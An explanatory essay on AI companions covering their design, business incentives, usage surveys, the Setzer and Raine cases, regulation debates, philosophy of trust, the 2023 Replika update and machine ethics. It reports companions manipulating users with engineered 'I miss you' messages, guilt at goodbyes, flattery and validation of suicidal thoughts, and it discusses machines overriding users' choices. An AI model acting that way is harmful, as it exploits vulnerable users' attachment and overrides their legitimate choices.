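# Whether AI companions can be moral and trustworthy, and what rules would make them so

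## What is an AI companion, and why are there calls for rules?

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that a person uses for a continuing social or emotional relationship. The person may treat it as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner, or just use it for company. Some firms sell products for this purpose, but people have also turned ordinary assistants into companions over months of talking to them.

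The idea is much older than the current technology. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and reflecting their statements back to them. ELIZA had no grasp of meaning, yet some users thought it understood them. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 with long-term emotional connection as its main design goal. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can keep up a conversation about almost anything, arrived in the early 2020s.

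Replika is a typical dedicated app, advertised on its website as "The AI companion who cares". ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, but many people have grown attached to it too. When its maker, OpenAI, replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, attached users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying users, as Claypool (2026) recounts in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The best-known companion robot is PARO, a therapeutic seal that the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata developed for older people and people with dementia. PARO does not talk, but newer robots combine a body with conversational software.

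People use dedicated companion apps and general-purpose chatbots for many of the same things, so a law can't neatly regulate the first and ignore the second. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Ladak, Noh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. They found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT for emotional support. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, defines a companion chatbot by its design and marketing but concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy. It cites a British survey in which teenagers' favourite companion was ChatGPT, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who seek emotional support from AI use a chatbot marketed for companionship. This is why the definition at the top of this section is based on use.

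### How a companion works

An AI companion is built around a language model, which predicts, piece by piece, how a given text is likely to continue. On its own, the model can converse fluently but has little distinct personality.

The character comes from a persona prompt, a set of instructions that the provider's software adds before the conversation. The prompt can specify a name, a way of speaking, a life story and a relationship to the user. Developers also train the model further so that it more readily adopts a warm or playful tone.

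A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. The companion's software saves things the user has mentioned, such as a sister's name or a job interview on Thursday, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives before it replies. When a companion asks on Thursday evening how the interview went, the model has generated a plausible next line from a document containing the persona, a saved note about the interview and the latest messages, though to the user it looks like a friend remembering.

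A model also produces text only when a program calls it. Usually the user's message triggers the call, but a timer can too, which is how a companion "writes first". Claypool gives the example of an "I miss you" message that arrives when the user has not opened the app for a while. JCOTS describes related techniques within the conversation, where the companion asks follow-up questions to keep it going and expresses sadness when the user tries to leave.

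Some products add a voice, a moving face or a physical body. For instance, xAI gave paying subscribers to its chatbot Grok a set of animated characters, including Ani, a sexualized anime girl who greeted users by offering to take care of them.

The provider, the company that runs the companion, controls all of these parts. It can rewrite the persona, delete the memories or swap the model overnight, and the user may learn of it only because the companion sounds different.

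### How attachment earns money

The simplest source of income is a flat monthly subscription. The provider earns more the longer a user stays subscribed, and someone who has become attached to a companion has a strong reason not to cancel. Longer conversations bring in no extra subscription income, and each extra reply adds to the provider's computing costs.

In-app purchases act more directly on the user's attachment to the companion. An app can sell clothes for the companion's avatar, or let the user unlock them by coming back every day. JCOTS lists login streaks, points and digital items among the design features that may contribute to dependency.

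A companion funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, as social media does. Companions also attract advertisers because people tell a companion things they tell nobody else. Claypool says that OpenAI, Snap and Meta have all announced plans to use chat data for commercial purposes such as targeted advertising. Companies can also use conversations to train the next version of the product.

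The market for dedicated apps is still small. According to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures, cited by Claypool, at least 337 companion apps were earning revenue in 2025, more than a third of them released that year, and together they were on track for a little over $120 million in annual income. But average daily use of Character.AI, a popular app on which users talk to invented characters, reached 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok.

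A provider might resist this incentive because it thinks a reputation for harming lonely people is bad for business, or because it cares about its users. But the incentive creates a problem that most software businesses do not face, since the most valuable customers may be the people who are struggling most. Claypool describes a Harvard Business School case study of Replika in which the company found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, emotional trauma, terminal illness or divorce. Executives considered turning the app into a mental health product but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, worried about the risks of "catering to people on the edge".

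### How many people use companions

This depends almost entirely on what one counts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, with a narrow question about companionship. Elon University's researchers used a much broader definition in May. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) defines an "AI companion user" as anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. The two sets of results are side by side below. The starred figures refer to adults who use the internet, and two of them come from multiplying the centre's percentages together.

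| What counted as use | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any of seven personal purposes, including amusement | 27%* | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| Regarding the AI as a friend | about 8%* | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Turning to AI when lonely | about 5%* | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |

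Estimates are closer when surveys define AI companionship more similarly. About one American adult in twenty uses AI for company, and perhaps one in ten uses it for emotional support. When headlines report that a quarter of the population has AI companions, most of those people are using AI to entertain themselves. The Elon figures also confirm that little of this happens in dedicated apps. Of the centre's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

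*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That is a small share of a very large total, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in 2025.

The figures are higher among young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of the Poles. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that they could not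 tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Many children use chatbots before they reach the minimum age, which is 13 for the most popular ones. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Its Youth AI Safety Institute reported in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including 36% of 9-year-olds. A quarter of the 9- to 12-year-olds did so every week. The question covered both chatbots and companions, so these figures don't show how many children use companions, and only 15% of the younger users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Still, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee,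 2026) reported that most children said they turned to chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The suicides of two teenagers helped bring AI companions to lawmakers' attention. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, died in 2024 after long use of Character.AI, and Adam Raine died in 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued, and in September 2025 Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and Raine's father, Matthew Raine, testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Matthew Raine said ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to withdraw from friends and family and had validated his darkest thoughts.

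Cases like these are good evidence of how harm can happen, because chat logs record what the software produced and when, and can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. After Raine's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", an alarming weakness in a product that some people talk to for hours every day.

They are poor evidence of how often it happens. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk to many people who are already suicidal; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the number at about 1,500 a week. Some will die regardless of how the chatbot responds. To find out whether companions raise the risk, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, and JCOTS found little evidence of that kind. The same caution applies to the hopeful stories. In a survey of 1,000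 student users of Replika, 3% credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts, but nobody knows what would have happened to them without it.

There may also be cases that nobody has identified. A death becomes a known case only if somebody looks at the chats, and the provider may hold them. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI called them trade secrets.

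### Who wants rules, and who wants to wait

Bereaved parents are the most visible of those asking for legislation, but many others are asking too. Prinstein (2025) brought the American Psychological Association's recommendations to the same Senate hearing, and Torney (2025) brought Common Sense Media's. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* points out that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots while only 37% of their parents knew about it, which makes it hard to leave the matter to families. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general has written to the AI companies about child safety, and Public Citizen has drafted a model state law. In Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee's bill summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), cites reports of emotional dependency and criticizes companies' use of rewards, nudges and notifications. State legislators moved fastest. By JCOTS's count, they introduced almost 100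 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed legislation by the end of July.

Pew found in June 2026 that 39% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

The other side consists mostly of think tanks that worry about the effects of bad rules, though hardly anyone in the debate defends the status quo. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* warns that a patchwork of state laws would split the market and make compliance more expensive. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, time limits and the "addiction" narrative, but supports parental controls,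 more research and measures for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

They disagree about how much to do before the evidence is in. Greene-Sanders (2026), in *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a paper for the US Congress, suggests that lawmakers could fund long-term studies of the effects. JCOTS thinks that waiting for such studies would repeat a mistake made with social media. It argues that companies kept the relevant data to themselves, independent research was slow for years, and the lack of conclusive findings then became a reason to do nothing. JCOTS wants lawmakers to legislate now against the most extreme harms and make providers disclose what researchers need. Its position seems stronger on disclosure, since such studies depend on data that only the providers have. Its argument is weaker for any particular ban, because a well-meant ban can do nothing, or cut off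 somebody who was getting real comfort.

Whether a rule is any good depends on ethical, technical and legal questions that the public debate tends to treat as one. The "I miss you" message raises all three. The ethical question is whether a companion should send it at all, given that the software misses nobody. If it shouldn't, the developer has to get a language model to avoid this sort of pressure reliably, in the thousandth conversation as well as the first, and whether training can do that is an open technical question. Even if one conscientious company succeeds, its competitors may prefer the version that brings users back. To stop them, a legislature would need wording that bans the manipulative message without also banning a friendly reminder, and someone able to check that companies comply.

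## What would it mean to trust a companion, and whom would the user be trusting?

To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way, as people do with clocks, lifts and the habits of strangers. Trust involves more than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 essay that shaped much of the later philosophy on the subject, Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he had never kept his hours for their sake.

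On Baier's account, someone who trusts another person depends on that person's goodwill and accepts the risk that it won't last, which is why broken trust feels like betrayal. She described trusting as leaving something one values in another's care, with some freedom to decide how to look after it. A woman who confides her troubles to a friend expects sympathy and discretion, and would be annoyed if the friend began managing her life. Users of AI companions similarly entrust someone with their secrets, and often with helping them through a bad night.

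Suppose that on one of those nights a companion says "I'll always be here for you". A user who merely relies on it takes this to mean that the app will open and reply tomorrow. A user who trusts it, in Baier's sense, believes the words come from someone who wants her to be all right and will stay for that reason. The sentence deserves that trust only if there is such goodwill somewhere behind it. Baier also thought that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. The user's trust fails this test if she would stop trusting on learning that the provider kept the sentence in because it reduces cancellations.

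Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, thought that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes her example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who gets used to eating the leftovers. On a day when there are none, the colleague goes hungry but has no complaint, because nobody had undertaken to feed him. If the person had promised to feed him, the lack of leftovers would be a breach of trust. Hawley did not think trust depended on goodwill. A patient can trust a doctor who dislikes him to keep his records private, because the doctor has taken on that duty.

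Hawley also distinguishes being unreliable from being untrustworthy, as Lewendon-Evans explains in a review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy* (2019). A friend who never offered to help with the move has broken no trust by staying at home. It follows that trustworthy people are careful about what they promise, so one should ask whether anybody has committed to what the companion's sentence says, that it will be there. Only the provider can keep that promise, and it has declined to make it if its terms of service reserve the right to close the app at any time.

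### Can a person trust a machine at all?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argued that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. The paper criticized a European Commission expert group that had made "trustworthy AI" its aim. According to *Keep Trusting*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had called the idea "conceptual nonsense".

Ryan considers three kinds of account of trust and argues that none of them shows AI can be trusted. On what he calls rational accounts, trusting somebody means only predicting that they will do as expected. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour without trusting him. Affective accounts, including Baier's, require goodwill, and Ryan holds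 that an AI system feels nothing and so can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Normative accounts require a party who ought to do the thing and who deserves blame for failing. Ryan argues that software can't take responsibility, so he assigns responsibility to the people who develop and deploy it.

He was writing about the single-purpose AI of 2020, and he described its emotional displays as pre-programmed responses. That description doesn't fit current language models well, since they hold long conversations that nobody scripted. Most of his conclusion still holds, though. Fluent conversation doesn't show that a model feels anything, and a harmed user still can't get an explanation or compensation from a persona.

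*Caveat usor* (2023), whose title is Latin for "let the user beware", accepts that some forms of trust need motives and feelings that current AI lacks. But it holds that people also trust something when they stop questioning it, as a climber stops wondering about the rope. Someone who no longer checks whether a companion's advice is any good trusts it in this sense, even if the companion has no motives or feelings. The paper doesn't recommend this attitude.

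*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) adds that "reliance" fits AI rather badly too, because people rely on things that behave predictably, and a system that learns from data and improvises its answers often doesn't. The paper also points out that many users know they are talking to a machine, yet experience the relationship as one of trust and make themselves vulnerable in it. Ryan can answer that such trust exists but is misplaced.

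Another reply leaves out motives. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp count an AI system as trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethical limits, according to Kara's summary for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. This works for a tumour scanner because everyone agrees on its function. But a companion's user may think its function is to comfort her, while the provider's managers judge it by how many people renew their subscriptions. We can't use the theory to judge whether the companion is trustworthy until someone decides whose intention counts.

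Ryan and his critics disagree less in practice than they seem to. They all accept that people take a trusting attitude towards machines and can be hurt by it. Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy machines helps companies shift blame onto their products. This worry seems well founded for companions. When a companion tells a user "I'll always be here for you" and this turns out to be false, someone should be held responsible, and only the provider can be.

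### Trusting the provider

Ryan accepts that people can trust organizations. A passenger can trust an airline, and resent it for bad service, without having any particular employee in mind. In Manzini and colleagues' account, users can likewise trust both the AI assistant and its developer. They expect competence from each, and also what the paper calls alignment, which means acting in keeping with the user's values and interests. A trustworthy assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its user. Building one requires developers with the necessary skill, motives and commitments.

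Applied to the companion's sentence, competence means that the service stays up, remembers what matters and can handle a user in crisis. Alignment means that its presence is good for the user, which sometimes means encouraging her to call her sister instead. The provider needs the ability to build such a companion and the willingness to keep it that way when a clingier version would earn more.

That willingness is the difficult part. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, imagine a user who regards her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Baier had earlier described the same limit with a shopkeeper, whom one can trust to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of his profits. A companion's provider earns money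 from users' attachment, so its profits may conflict with their welfare every day.

Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a company. She thought that resentment and similar reactions, which many philosophers treat as the mark of trust, make sense only towards people, and that anger at a firm is really anger at its members or at society. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, takes this doubt seriously but thinks Hawley's own emphasis on commitments offers an answer. On Bennett's view, to trust a group is to rely on it because one thinks well of its commitments and its ability to act on them. Reliance alone isn't enough, since a corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to stay out of prison without trusting them. A company can publish a commitment and organize itself to keep it, so this account seems enough to make sense of trusting a provider, even if the company doesn't love anyone.

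Manzini and colleagues report a philosophical view that people should look for guarantees instead of trusting when they can't judge the other side's motives and their interests may conflict. A patient who has never met the surgeon can rely on licensing rules. Most companion users are in a similar position with the provider, but have no licensing rules to rely on.

### Why the feeling of trust is not evidence

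The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to the idea that society simply needs more trust. In a passage that Ryan quotes, she observes that deceivers attract trust and honest people fail to get it. The sensible aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and no one else.

Companions are very good at producing a feeling of trust. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 Replika users from online forums to rate several relationships, including how much they could count on the other party "when things go wrong". They rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member. These users were enthusiasts, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it shows how strong the feeling can get.

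A feeling of trust is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companions produce it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Between people, it sometimes is evidence, as when a friend has earned it by turning up for ten years. A companion's warmth takes the provider almost no effort, and a provider that cares about its users might write much the same persona prompt as one that only wants their subscriptions. If anything, the second provider has more reason to make its companion warm. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour can make up for low reliability in users' eyes, so users may still feel trust when the product performs badly. Kara complains that the industry has turned trust into a problem of user experience, asking how to make people want to trust a system before asking whether they should.

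Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. Bennett describes three ways to find out whether a local factory is polluting the water: believe the company's public statements, read the figures it gives the regulator, or test the water. A companion user can usually do only the first. Manzini and colleagues want evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's internal practices and outside oversight. For the sentence about always being there, useful evidence might be an independent test of how the companion handles long conversations, a record of how the provider managed earlier updates, and an enforced rule about closing the service.

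Months of good conversations also give the user some reason to trust a companion. But they are evidence about the version that took part in them, and the provider can replace that version overnight.

### Replika's update of February 2023

In 2023, Replika's owner, Luka, changed how its users' companions behaved. On February 3 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play everywhere, including for adults who had paid for it. Companions that had flirted with their users for months now answered with "let's change the subject". Users described a sudden rejection, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide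 hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their emotional tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of that rise came from people posting more overall, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no comparable rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Two of them read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness, and 40 of those tied it to having lost their Replika altogether.

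Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The increase is worrying, but it doesn't show that most of the forum was in crisis, and a count of posts can't measure how many people became ill. Mentions of "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Quite a few users were therefore grieving for a partner, complaining to a company, or both.

The attachment was not new. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) examined 14,081 Replika forum comments from 2017 to the start of 2021, when the app's software was far cruder, and found intimate language in half of them. The true share may be lower, because the keywords included phrases such as "I love", which could also catch someone who loves the app. Still, the study suggests that ordinary faults, such as a companion forgetting things or sounding scripted, also hurt users emotionally.

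De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments to find out what upsets people, asking companion users to imagine an update. In one, with 320 users, the companion became cold and lost interest in deep conversation. Users rated how much they would mourn at an average of 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 when the update changed nothing. In another experiment, with 302 users, the update was an improvement. Better language skills raised mourning only slightly, from 14 to 21, but an upgrade that let the companion talk to thousands of people at once, and be in love with more than 600 of them, raised it to 40. In both experiments, users mourned largely because they felt that the original companion was gone. The changes were imagined, but the reactions fit what people wrote on Reddit.

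### Lange's argument about who controls the relationship

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that episodes like this reveal a moral problem that would remain even if the AI behaved perfectly. A conversation with a companion has three parties, although it appears to have two, because the provider decides how the companion responds and can later change this. Lange admits that everybody knows companies make these products, but he claims that this fact matters morally.

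He argues that personal relationships such as friendship require three conditions. The first, independence, is that what each party contributes comes from that party and not from an outsider's specifications. A friend's kindness is still her own, even though her upbringing shaped her. The second, non-control, is that no outsider can decide or alter at will how either party responds. The third, non-substitutability, is that no outsider can replace or remake one of the parties while the relationship formally continues. Meeting these conditions doesn't make a relationship valuable, but commitment and forgiveness require a kind of relationship that can't exist without them.

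Lange argues that companions fail all three. The provider writes the specifications, and the model improvises only within limits the provider has set. The provider can change those limits at any time, and when it replaces the model, the chat history continues but whatever produced it is gone. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power", meaning that the provider can change how the companion interacts from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold it to account.

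Lange compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under Roxane's balcony and feeds Christian the words that win her. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and speaking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. So Lange doesn't think telling users they are talking to an AI product solves the problem.

Lange's argument that the arrangement is wrong, and not just odd, starts from the principle that anyone who deliberately leads others to count on something takes on obligations about it. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's confidence can't escape those obligations by saying that she never formally promised anything. If her firm designed the scripts and follow-up calls that won the client over, the firm is responsible too. This part of the argument is hard to dispute. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining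 trust*, thought it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave wrong.

Lange goes further, arguing that even a provider that compensates its users fairly and gives notice of every change does something wrong if its design invites the expectations of a personal relationship and its own structure can't support them. He calls this wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts heavily against the design but can be outweighed by other reasons. A companion that brought real comfort to isolated people might still be permissible overall.

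Three consequences follow, and the Replika update illustrates each. Lange calls the first normative hollowing. The companion's expressions of care invite the user to expect commitment, but they bind nobody in the conversation. When the affectionate replies stopped, the companion had broken no promise, because it could not make one. The second is displaced vulnerability. Users had disclosed intimate things to a persona, and a company they weren't talking to then changed the policy that governed those disclosures. The third is structural irreconcilability. A friend who betrays a confidence can apologize and win back trust, but Replika's users could only continue with a reconfigured companion that had nothing to apologize for.

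Lange argues that even restoring the old version wouldn't be reconciliation, because it would be one more product decision. He is right, but he may be asking too much. Users complained to Luka, and many of them got their companions back. That is more than most human apologies achieve. The users knew whom to blame, and public pressure on the company partly worked. This fits Manzini and colleagues' view that the developer is a proper target of trust better than it fits the idea that users have nobody to address. Lange could reply that the users won as customers, while their trust had been in the persona. He would be right about the trust, but it isn't obvious that a company owes anyone more than a good response to a customer's complaint.

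The case also shows that providers can have legitimate reasons to revise a companion. Luka acted because a regulator was worried about children. Providers also need to be able to undo their own mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. But Luka handled its change badly by imposing it on everyone, including adults, without warning or explanation.

### Does the argument count against human relationships too?

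Third parties can end many human relationships. Parents can dismiss a nanny their child loves, and an agency can move a care worker to another town. If Lange's argument counted against every relationship that a third party can end, it would be far too broad.

Lange denies that a nanny is a parallel case. The parents set her hours and can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but they can't change her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else, and then everyone can see that one relationship has ended and another has begun. The parents can end the relationship, but the control Lange objects to also requires that an outsider can determine how the other party responds and alter it without resistance. He says the same of a barista, whose manager chooses the menu and the uniform but not how she chats with customers.

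This defence works for updates, but less well when a provider shuts a companion down, because then nothing continues under the old name and the provider looks more like the parents who dismissed the nanny. Any complaint has to rest on Lange's simpler principle about encouraging people to rely on something. That principle also applies to humans. An agency that sells a lonely widower a weekly visitor, and encourages him to think of the visitor as a friend, owes him some warning before it sends the visitor elsewhere.

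Some human arrangements also fail Lange's conditions almost completely. A firm could employ people in shifts to write messages as one invented girlfriend. It could dictate her character, rewrite it when sales drop and swap the writers without telling the customer. Every word would come from a human being, yet the customer would be in nearly the same position as a Replika user. Lange's argument rightly counts against such a firm. A worker could refuse the script or warn the customer, which makes the human version slightly less bad.

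### What a provider would have to do

Lange proposes three design principles, which he says can reduce the problem but not remove it. The first is that providers shouldn't design companions that make commitments the providers are unwilling to sustain. His example is "I'll always be here for you". He says the provider should either stand behind what that sentence foreseeably conveys or design the companion not to say it. Hawley's account leads to the same advice. Since no company can guarantee "always", a careful provider would train the companion to avoid the word. The companion could instead tell users that the app is open at any hour, and that the company will give them three months' notice before changing the persona or closing the service. This is much less comforting, but a user could hold the company to it.

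The second principle is to separate the provider's commercial interests from its power to revise the companion, just as financial rules keep advisers from acting on conflicts of interest. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. The third principle is continuity. Providers should offer help when a service closes, let users take their chat history elsewhere, and announce personality changes in advance and give users time to opt out.

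There is some evidence on the last of these. In the experiment where a companion turned cold, De Freitas and colleagues told half of the users that they could return to the earlier version. Average mourning fell from 51 to 39, still well above the 16 reported by users who had the same option after an update that changed nothing. An option to go back helps but doesn't make a bad update harmless. The experiment with upgrades suggests that notice should cover improvements too, since a provider's engineers may not realize which ones will feel like a loss.

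Lange thinks the obligations are weaker for general-purpose chatbots but still exist. A provider that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion must either design it to avoid that role or accept the duties that come with permitting it.

He exempts companions that users run and control on their own computers, since no outsider can then change the relationship. This is the most complete protection against another update like Replika's. But the user can also rewrite the companion at will, which people can't do to their friends, and no company can step in to fix it if it starts giving dangerous replies to someone who is suicidal.

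## Can a companion be moral, or can it only behave well?

Well before chatbots were good enough to confide in, philosophers and engineers were asking whether a machine could be moral. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical agent, using "robot" to mean software as well as hardware.

The lowest grade, an ethical impact agent, is any machine whose operation helps or harms people. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* compares the first grade to an ordinary knife and the second to the blunt plastic one that comes with airline food. An explicit ethical agent can identify what matters ethically in many kinds of situation and work out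 a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human.

Every companion is an ethical impact agent. Many are also implicit ethical agents, for instance because the software displays a crisis line's number when a message mentions suicide. Moor pointed out that designers can also build in a vice. A companion instructed to sound hurt whenever the user says goodbye has such a vice, and it may well display the crisis line's number too.

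It is harder to say whether any companion is an explicit ethical agent. Moor thought such machines were still futuristic, but a current language model can list the considerations in a family quarrel, weigh them and defend a recommendation. He proposed testing a machine's ethical competence mainly by asking it to justify its decisions, since people disagree too much about the decisions themselves. Many companions would do well on that test, but it is much weaker than it was in 2009, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision, however it reached that decision. Nobody has shown that a companion is a full ethical agent.

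### Rules from above and conduct learned from examples

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) set out two main ways to build an explicit ethical agent, which Sparrow (2021) summarises in *Why machines cannot be moral*. In the top-down approach, people decide what being ethical consists of and program the machine accordingly. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from a large collection of ethical texts and judgements.

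Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the best-known top-down scheme. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Moor thought the laws sounded reasonable until one applied them thoroughly. The first law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, and a robotic assistant might obstruct its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk. A companion following the same law could refuse to help a shy user prepare for a first date.

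Rules do have advantages. *A moral companion* cites the computer scientist Donald Michie, who said in the 1960s that drivers would prefer a traffic light to a policeman because they could trust the light to be fair. Anyone can also see what rule a traffic light follows.

The learned approach has been far more successful than most people expected. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), training on internet-scale text, then on following instructions and on feedback from human raters, was enough to produce at least some kind of moral reasoning. Learned conduct can cope with situations nobody listed in advance. But it also inherits the faults of its examples, so a model will learn to agree with people if its raters enjoy being agreed with.

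Companions combine the two approaches. The provider writes rules into the persona prompt, and some developers train their models on written codes of conduct, but a learned model applies them. The effect of a rule in a prompt therefore depends on how the model interprets and follows it.

### The case against building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reviewed the reasons given in the literature for building artificial moral agents and rejected all of them. They used the term for machines that reason morally without a human's real-time input, in a way that goes beyond safety.

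One argument for building moral machines was that they are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can do harm, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the human operator. Their reply works for PARO, a robotic seal much like the dog, but less well for a companion that talks. When a user asks whether to leave her husband, she gives the companion a moral role whether or not its designers wanted it to have one, and even if it changes the subject, that will affect what she does.

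Another reason was that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawnmowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, and no one calls these moral. If safety is the aim, they say, engineers should call the result a safe robot. Calling it moral encourages users to believe that the machine may care about them, which could also make it more profitable. The point about marketing seems right, but part of the disagreement is about definitions. In a reply, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) also count machines designed to avoid unethical consequences as artificial moral agents, so a safe robot may already be one by their definition.

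The argument from complexity has held up better. Its supporters say that engineers can't foresee every situation a complex machine will face, so the machine needs some moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use such a machine. DeepMind's AlphaGo makes unpredictable moves, but they are harmless because it can only play Go. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) accept in *Beyond Verdicts* that restriction can work for AI agents if developers can anticipate all the ethical considerations and resolve the conflicts ahead of time. Otherwise, they argue, the system has to do ethical reasoning on the spot. Developers can't anticipate everything for companions, because people want them for their ability to talk about anything. One could still conclude that nobody should sell companions.

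Some machine ethicists hoped that moral competence in machines would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to call machines both unpredictable and trustworthy, though they admit that people trust unpredictable people.

Refusing can also be wrong, which is a problem for those who hoped that a moral machine would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman escaping a violent partner after a few drinks, whose car detects the alcohol and won't start. They also imagine an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Bringing it may contribute to his poor health, but refusing overrides him in his own home. Moor similarly worried that even if a robot were competent to choose somebody's dinner, she would probably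 still prefer to choose for herself. The wine case is less of a dilemma for a machine that can talk, because it can bring the glass and mention that it is the fourth.

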